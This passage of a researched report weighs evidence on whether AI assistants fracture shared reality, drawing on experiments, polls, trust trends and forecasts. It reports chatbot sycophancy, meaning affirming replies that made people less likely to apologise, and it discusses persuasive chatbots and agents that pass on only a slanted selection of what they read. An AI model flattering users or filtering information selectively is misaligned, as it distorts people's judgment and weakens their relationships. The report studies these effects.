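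| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which are the most relevant. They did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm. Participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. An exploratory analysis suggests that the effects arose partly because affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

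Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After an affirming reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. The relative difference could be larger when both sides ask for advice. If the two people's decisions were independent, neither would apologise or admit fault in 25% of quarrels where both received affirming replies (0.5 × 0.5), compared with about 6% where both received disapproving ones (0.25 × 0.25).

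The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, and the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much the affirming replies hardened people and how much the disapproving ones softened them. A friend might also have taken a participant's side, though probably less often than a chatbot would. The researchers measured intentions straight after the advice and did not follow up to see who apologised. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about when an apology is due.

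These quarrels were between people who knew each other, so the results provide little evidence about trust in strangers or acceptance of courts. They do show one way assistants could weaken social ties even if every assistant reported the same public facts.

### Confiding in chatbots, and other everyday uses

Many people now tell chatbots things they don't tell other people. In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,126 American adults, 13% said they had told a chatbot a problem or secret that they had not told anyone else. Among those under 30, the figure was 23%. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of adults under 30 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of people for "serious conversations".

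*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covered people who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months. They made up 27% of adult internet users, including anyone who had used a chatbot for entertainment. Of this group, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people. That is about 11% of all adult internet users (0.27 × 0.39), close to YouGov's figure.

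Confiding in a chatbot doesn't necessarily replace talking to a friend, because the person might otherwise have told nobody. In the Elon survey, 59% of respondents preferred talking to friends and family, 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Only 6% said their chatbot sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people, though 35% said it sometimes agreed with them too much.

Most people who use chatbots notice no effect on their loneliness. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) surveyed 496 Americans, of whom 45% said chatbots had made no difference, 10% said they felt less lonely and 5% said they felt lonelier. The rest had never used one. However, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that Americans were more likely to think chatbots hurt people who use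 them for loneliness, depression or stress than help them. Lonely people are a small part of Verasight's sample, so chatbots could hurt them even if most users notice no effect.

Individual stories are also mixed. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes a woman in Texas who discovered that her boyfriend had been complaining about her to ChatGPT. It also describes a man who said ChatGPT had helped him understand how he and his wife had misread each other. He said therapy had taught him to use it that way instead of for validation.

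AI has also helped with public consultation outside experiments. Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked its residents how the area should change over the next 25 years. Tech Brew's *How a small Kentucky city used AI to help chart a course* (2025) reports that they sent in nearly 4,000 responses and cast more than a million votes on them in a month, and that a Google tool based on a language model summarised the results. This shows that people will take part and that a model can handle the volume, but not that the residents trusted each other or their council more afterwards.

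The surveys and the Kentucky consultation show that people use AI in these ways in ordinary life. The lasting effects on cohesion are still unknown because the experiments on apologies, feelings about political parties and group agreement mostly measured people right after sessions arranged by researchers. A better test could follow the design of the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, in which voters used a chatbot for their own purposes. Researchers could give half the volunteers a less sycophantic version, then ask everyone months later which quarrels they had mended and whether they think most people can be trusted.

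## Whether the fracturing is speeding up

Some pessimists think AI is fracturing shared reality faster and faster. They could mean that assistants are reaching more people, that each answer changes beliefs more than it used to, or that division is causing further division. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

Assistants are reaching more people, but about half of American adults already use chatbots, so that share can at most double. Use of chatbots for news is also growing unevenly. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but it stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain.

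There is less evidence on whether each answer is more persuasive than before. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment with successive models and similar participants. The eight-week field experiment on hidden arguments found no sign that their effect was growing, but it couldn't show whether next year's models will be more persuasive.

### When a gap feeds itself

Suppose that 10 percentage points separate two political camps in how many people believe crime has risen, and that each round multiplies this gap by a factor *g*. A round could be a year, or the time between two versions of an assistant. Then

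gap after *n* rounds = 10 × *g*^*n*

If *g* is 1.2, the gap roughly doubles in four rounds, to 20.7 points, while a *g* of 0.8 shrinks it to 4.1 points over the same period. The gap widens from round to round only when *g* is above 1, and it can't widen forever because it can't exceed 100 points.

A gap can also grow when *g* is below 1, if something else keeps adding to it, such as politicians who repeat a false claim. In that case

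next gap = *g* × current gap + outside push

| Round | *g* = 1.2, no outside push | *g* = 0.8, outside push of 4 points | *g* = 0.8, no outside push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 15.9 | 4.1 |

After one round, the self-feeding gap would look the same as the one that politicians are widening. They differ only later, when the first grows by ever larger steps and the second levels off at 20 points. Surveys would struggle to detect the difference even then, because with 2,500 people from each camp in every survey, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 4 points, twice the change in the first round.

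To measure *g*, researchers would have to ask the same people the same factual questions over several rounds, and record which assistants they used and what answers they got. They would have to assign assistants at random, because people who choose a partisan assistant may already be drifting away from everyone else. They would also need to track how users' feedback changes the assistants. No study has done all this, so *g* is unknown. Simulations of political sorting by Törnberg and colleagues imply a *g* of about 1.02 per round for the gap between assistants, or about 0.98 if users care half as much about politics when choosing an assistant.

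### Trust before and after ChatGPT

The most direct evidence would be a long record of what each party's supporters believe about the same facts. Some of the widest gaps between Republicans and Democrats, such as whether people cause climate change and who won the 2020 election, opened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Assistants didn't create those gaps, though they may have widened or narrowed them since. Other beliefs, such as those about the economy, are hard to track over time because they tend to swing when a new president takes office.

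Pollsters have asked about trust more consistently. Trust in sources is only part of a shared reality, but it affects whether people can settle future disputes. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters who have at least some trust in national news organisations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

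| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Chance that a random Democrat and a random Republican both trust national news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 83% | 70% | 13 points | 58% |
| June 2021 | 78% | 35% | 43 points | 27% |
| August 2022 | 77% | 42% | 35 points | 32% |
| September 2025 | 69% | 44% | 25 points | 30% |
| September 2026 | 73% | 50% | 23 points | 37% |

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in national news more than tripled before ChatGPT existed and has narrowed since. Between 2022 and 2025, it narrowed mostly because Democrats lost trust, so the two parties were no better able to settle an argument with a news report. In the year to September 2026, trust grew in both parties, and the chance that a Democrat and a Republican both trust national news rose from 30% to 37%. Trust can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with technology.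 Among all adults, it fell from 67% in March 2025 to 56% six months later.

Answers to Gallup's question about trust in the mass media show a similar pattern. Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) reports that trust fell by 19 points among Democrats and 6 among Republicans between 2022 and 2025. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Republicans' trust then rose from 8% to 22% in the year to September 2026, while Democrats' slipped from 51% to 50%. The gap between the parties therefore narrowed from about 56 points in 2022 to 43 in 2025 and 28 in 2026.

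Confidence in other institutions has split further along party lines. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* puts average confidence at 27% in 2026, the same as in 2022, but Republicans are now 13 points more confident than Democrats, the largest gap on record. On the Supreme Court, whose rulings are supposed to end disputes, the gap is 40 points. Gallup found that confidence now depends on who holds political power. It traces the decline to 1979, through several steep drops, and attributes it to recessions, the Iraq War and clergy abuse scandals, among other things. Trust in the federal government fell even earlier, from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974, according to Pew Research Center.

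One measure of agreement on sources has hardly changed since 2021. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 60% of Americans said that people who study a subject for many years usually make better policy decisions about it than others do. The figure was 61% in 2021 and 59% in 2024.

#### Trust in strangers

*Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. It was still 34% in a 2023–24 poll, after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest several possible causes of the decline, including inequality, political polarisation and time spent alone, but can't say which mattered.

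Pew also asks a version of the question whose other answer is that most people *can't* be trusted. Fewer people choose such a harsh answer, so the figures for trust are higher. Trust ranged from 52% to 59% between 2018 and February 2025, then fell from 55% to 46% by November 2025. This is the sharpest recent change in any of these series, and the one that best fits the pessimists' account.

It's a single reading, however. A Marquette University Law School poll from the same month, reported by the Badger Institute, put trust in others at 51%, only 4 points lower than in 2021. Pew also asked its November question about trust right after one on the future of the American political system, which may have made respondents gloomier. And those nine months included the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk and a 43-day government shutdown.

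### Other countries

The American decline is not typical of the world. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) draws on 20 years of surveys in more than 140 countries. In the median country, confidence in courts, elections, banks and the military is higher than it was 20 years ago, and confidence in national governments is about the same. The United States, Britain and France are exceptions. Some people in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly, but the trend also appears in liberal democracies, where median confidence in the national government rose from 35% in 2012 to 47% in 2025. Median confidence there in the honesty of elections peaked at 67% in 2024 and was 64% in 2025, in line with its long-term average.

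The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that overall trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, with declines in 29 of 48 markets. The sharpest drops were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in late 2025, and one of its slides is headed "Shared Reality Erodes Over 20 Years". Its trust index, which averages trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations, rose only from 56 to 57. The index fell from 48 to 42 in France, rose from 49 to 54 in Australia and stayed at 47 in the United States. The gap in trust between people with high and low incomes grew from 6 points in 2012 to 16 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and was 15 in 2026.

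A newer change in Edelman's data is more worrying. The share of people who get information at least weekly from sources with a different political leaning fell from 45% to 39% in one year, with significant drops in 20 of the 28 countries. DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, cites this figure as evidence of a deepening split over facts and sources that won't easily reverse. But the fall might also include people who stopped reading the other side's newspaper and now ask an assistant for both sides of the argument. Edelman also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it advises companies on trust and recommends that employers help repair it.

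### Why the trends can't yet settle the matter

In the years when AI assistants spread, Americans' trust in news became less divided by party, while their confidence in institutions became more divided by party. If assistants narrowed the first divide, it is unclear why they didn't keep the second from widening. Politics is a simpler explanation for much of this, since Republicans' confidence rose sharply after Donald Trump returned to office.

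Too few people also seem to get news from chatbots to explain the 14-point rise in Republicans' trust in the media in one year. If 6% of Americans use chatbots for news each week, and Republicans are typical, what those users read could change Republicans' trust by at most 6 points. Assistants could have a wider influence through other kinds of questions, or through AI-written text that people read elsewhere, but nobody has measured either effect on trust.

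Chatbot use for news doubled in South Korea and Greece, to 14% and 12%, but neither was among the four countries where trust in news fell most. Researchers could check across all 48 markets whether trust fell further where chatbot use grew faster. Even a clear pattern would not establish that chatbots lowered trust, because people may turn to chatbots after losing trust in the news.

In Edelman's survey, 37% said that the growing use of generative AI had affected their trust in people or institutions over the past five years, compared with 54% for inflation and 50% for misinformation. These answers don't reliably show AI's effect, because people may not know what changed their minds, and those who blame AI may be repeating what they have heard about it.

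### Why pessimists expect acceleration

Pessimists can accept that the surveys show little fracturing so far and still expect more, because the products are changing. An assistant with years of memories about a person has more information for tailoring its answers than one that starts every conversation afresh. An AI agent can also read on a person's behalf and pass on only a selection, so the person never sees the rest.

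Several filters in a row can have a larger effect than any one alone. In a hypothetical example, half of the day's stories support a reader's view and half oppose it, and a search tool is 1.5 times as likely to pick a supporting story as an opposing one. Supporting stories then make up 60% of its results. If the reader's agent chooses from those results with the same bias, supporting stories outnumber opposing ones by 2.25 to 1 and make up 69% of what it selects.

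An essay by the research organisation Forethought argues that good information and tools help people recognise better ones, while bad ones make this harder, so either condition can reinforce itself. Its examples are the Scientific Revolution, when good methods of inquiry helped people develop better ones, and cults that cut members off from friends who might question the group. AI adds other feedback loops. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and the first assistants shape what users expect and therefore what companies can sell. People may also trust an early, flawed assistant so much that a better one can't replace it. Finnveden's *Project ideas* similarly warns that people in a bad enough situation may no longer have the judgment to get out of it.

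Forethought also describes forces that would hold *g* down. Sustained deception takes effort and provokes opposition, and people who are misled eventually lose trust and find new ways to check claims. Forethought argues that AI could weaken both forces, because automated labour reduces the effort deception takes and because AI changes faster than people adapt. But it thinks the same loops could instead make people much better informed, so it mainly argues that early choices matter. It does not measure which way things are heading.

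### Two fears that outran the evidence

Sceptics have heard similar warnings before. In 2011, the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" to describe the fear that personalised search results and feeds would hide opposing views from people. Platformer's *Three social media narratives we can probably retire* reports that a later analysis of the research suggested it was time to relax about filter bubbles, fake news and online "rabbit holes".

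The second fear was that generative AI would wreck the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) recall predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and argue that traditional influences, including politicians' own lies, mattered more than AI. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* also found that AI had changed the information landscape less than people expected, though it warned of continuing risks, such as fakes released too late to debunk. Simon and Altay see the alarm as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which each new technology sets off much the same overreaction.

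They argue mainly that mass persuasion is hard, whatever the technology. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation or whether people saw the election as legitimate.

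Simon and Altay also describe an exception in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. Repetition doesn't make a claim more convincing to people who distrust its source, so an assistant that one party trusted and the other didn't could widen the gap between their beliefs each time it repeated a falsehood.

#### Whether the precedents apply to assistants

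The 2024 elections mainly tested the effects of forged material and targeted advertising, which reach people who didn't ask for them. Assistants differ because people seek out their answers and can question them. Advertising is therefore a poor guide to how much people will believe an assistant, and the large effects of persuasive conversations in experiments suggest that relying on it would lead to an underestimate. Chatbots were also less common in 2024, so even if AI did no harm in that year's elections, that would be weak evidence about what happens when most voters use a chatbot.

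The filter-bubble precedent is closer, because it also concerns personalised information. A feed selects from posts and articles that other people wrote, and most people also get news from television, friends or other websites. As long as they do, one slanted assistant can't cut them off from other accounts. An agent that gathered and rewrote nearly everything a person read could, but few people use one that way yet. As Matthews argues, assistants also start out more uniform than feeds did.

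The argument that most people follow little political news carries over best to AI assistants, because an assistant usually responds only when asked. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* uses this argument to predict that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. An agent that delivered a political briefing unprompted every morning would weaken the argument. Even without transforming anybody's views, reinforcement could push *g* slightly above 1 if two camps already read different sources and an assistant strengthened each camp's habits by a few per cent a year.

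The paper predicts that AI will make a bigger difference elsewhere, by helping groups with few resources produce political material and by letting governments build their preferred versions of events into the technology. Surveys of ordinary users might not show either effect for years.

### What experts expect

Simon and Altay cite a large survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 79% about its use to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. In the World Economic Forum's reports for 2024 and 2025, leaders from politics, business and the media listed both misinformation and the adverse effects of AI among the severe risks of the next two years. In a survey of the public in eight countries, 84% worried about the use of AI to create fake content.

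These figures measure concern, and someone can be extremely concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely. They are also more about falsehood and manipulation than factual divergence. AI researchers know a lot about what the systems may soon be able to do, but they aren't necessarily experts on how people form beliefs. Simon and Altay suspect that the "third-person effect", the tendency to think others are more easily misled than oneself, inflates such worries.

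The few predictions are hard to compare. Forethought considers it "decently likely" that people's grasp of the truth will become much better or much worse than it has ever been, while *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* expects that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. Neither gives a date or a measure. They could predict, for example, how far apart the parties will be in 2030 on a fixed list of factual questions, and whether the gap will have grown by more each year than the year before.
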